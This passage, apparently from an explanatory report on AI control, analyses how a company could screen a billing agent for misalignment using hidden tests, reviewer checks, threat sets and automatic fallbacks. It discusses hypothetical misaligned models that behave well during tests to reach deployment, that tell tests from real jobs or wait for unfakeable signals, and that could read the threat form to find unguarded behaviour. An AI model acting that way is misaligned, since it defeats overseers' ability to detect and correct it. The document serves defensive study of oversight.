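An AI with more to gain from harm is harder to catch, because it will do the job properly more often to reach deployment. For the same reason, it does less harm if it gets through. At R = 9, its probability of doing the job properly approaches 90 per cent as the number of tests grows. Chen and colleagues point out that a designer may then prefer to deploy even a misaligned AI. In the billing example, good work under gated access gains 80 and sabotage loses 20, so using an agent would be better than using none if it worked properly more than one time in five. Under open access, it would have to work properly more than nine times in ten.

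How worrying the 96 per cent figure is depends on how often Mythos 5.2 also considers during real jobs that it might be in a test. If it did so in 96 per cent of real jobs too, the thought wouldn't help it tell the two apart, and a misaligned model would have to be careful everywhere. If it did so in only 10 per cent of real jobs, a hostile model that misbehaved whenever the thought didn't occur would misbehave in 4 per cent of tests and 90 per cent of real jobs. A company therefore needs to measure how often the model has the thought during real work as well as in tests.

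Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough tests, the designer can still screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly when the tests are imperfect copies of deployment, with clues that only partly reveal to the AI which one it is in. The designer can also leave the AI's memory intact and make the number of tests random, but this works only if the designer makes a binding commitment to follow the plan. The plan sometimes requires deploying an AI that might be misaligned and, if it is, will certainly do harm. Without the commitment, the designer would back out, which would make the tests useless again.

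The result still depends on the AI having no sure way to tell a real job from a test, an assumption that *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also states explicitly. But a real agent may do thousands of jobs, and it could wait for a sign that no tester could fake. The assumption about memory is also a problem, because many agents keep notes from one job to the next. A billing agent that forgot the software after every change would be less useful, so relying on this kind of evidence also reduces usefulness.

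The billing company is better placed than most to run such tests because, under gated access, the agent submits a change and needn't see what happens to it afterwards. A job on an old copy of the software could look the same as a live one, so the company could mix the two at random.

### What the billing company can defend

The company can't plausibly exclude the adversarial model on the grounds that the agent is unable to do harm, because an agent that can repair billing software can also damage it. The agent's access and time limit only how much damage it could do. The saving of 50 units therefore depends on evidence about whether the agent is inclined to cause damage, which is the hardest kind of evidence to get.

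The company doesn't need very strong evidence if its reviewers are good, because gated access then has a higher expected payoff than sealed access as long as the chance of an adversarial model is below about 55 per cent. But if the reviewers caught nothing, the company would lose 900 units to an adversarial model, as under open access, and the chance would have to be below about 5 per cent for gated access to be better. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only one dangerous command in seven, which suggests that the company shouldn't assume its reviewers are good.

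The organisation deploying the agent can test its reviewers by having the model plant flaws in proposed changes. If they find all 30 planted flaws, the true share they miss is probably below 10 per cent. This is evidence about the model's ability to deceive the reviewers, so it stops being valid when a better model arrives. The payoff of −20 then has to be re-estimated too, even though no exclusion depends on it directly.

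If the company also left out the careless model, it would move to open access, and to justify that it would need to put the chance of an adversarial model below about 2.2 per cent. Evidence that justifies moving to gated access may therefore fall far short of justifying open access.

### A threat set that others can check

Someone outside the project should be able to check the company's reasoning without trusting the people who did it. The company could write its threat set in a form like the following example, whose entries are invented.

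| Entry | The billing company's answer | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | An aligned model and a careless one | Recalculate the worst outcomes and confirm that maximin selects gated access |
| Exclusions | A model that seeks the company's loss, for lack of inclination | Confirm that the reason doesn't rely on an existing defence |
| Evidence | No sabotage in 300 hidden tests; 30 of 30 planted flaws found | Rerun a random sample of the tests and plant new flaws |
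| Expiry date | 5 April 2027, or sooner if the model, its tools, its permissions or its memory change, or if a related model commits sabotage | Compare the entry with the version and settings in use |
| Fallback | Sealed access within an hour, using a key the agent can't reach | Hold a surprise drill |

The 300 clean tests would make it likely that the agent sabotages fewer than 1 per cent of jobs, but only if it can't tell the tests from real work. The outsider should also check whether the agent mentions being in a test more often during tests than during live jobs. Even if it doesn't, it may still recognise the tests without saying so.

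The company also has to keep the agent from reading the form, because an agent with access to the company's files could learn which behaviour nobody is guarding against. The IAEA likewise treats a detailed design basis threat as sensitive information.

The fallback should take effect automatically on the expiry date. If the date only triggers a meeting, a busy company may let the exclusion continue. Switching to sealed access can't undo earlier damage, but it restores the guarantee of 20 for later work. The IAEA similarly recommends deciding in advance which extra measures apply at each level of alert, so that operators don't have to invent them under pressure.

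Renewing the evidence need not reduce usefulness much. If the company has to use sealed access for one week in every four months while it repeats the tests, it loses about 3 more units on average with an aligned model. This raises the total loss from 20 units to about 23, compared with 70 for permanent sealed access.
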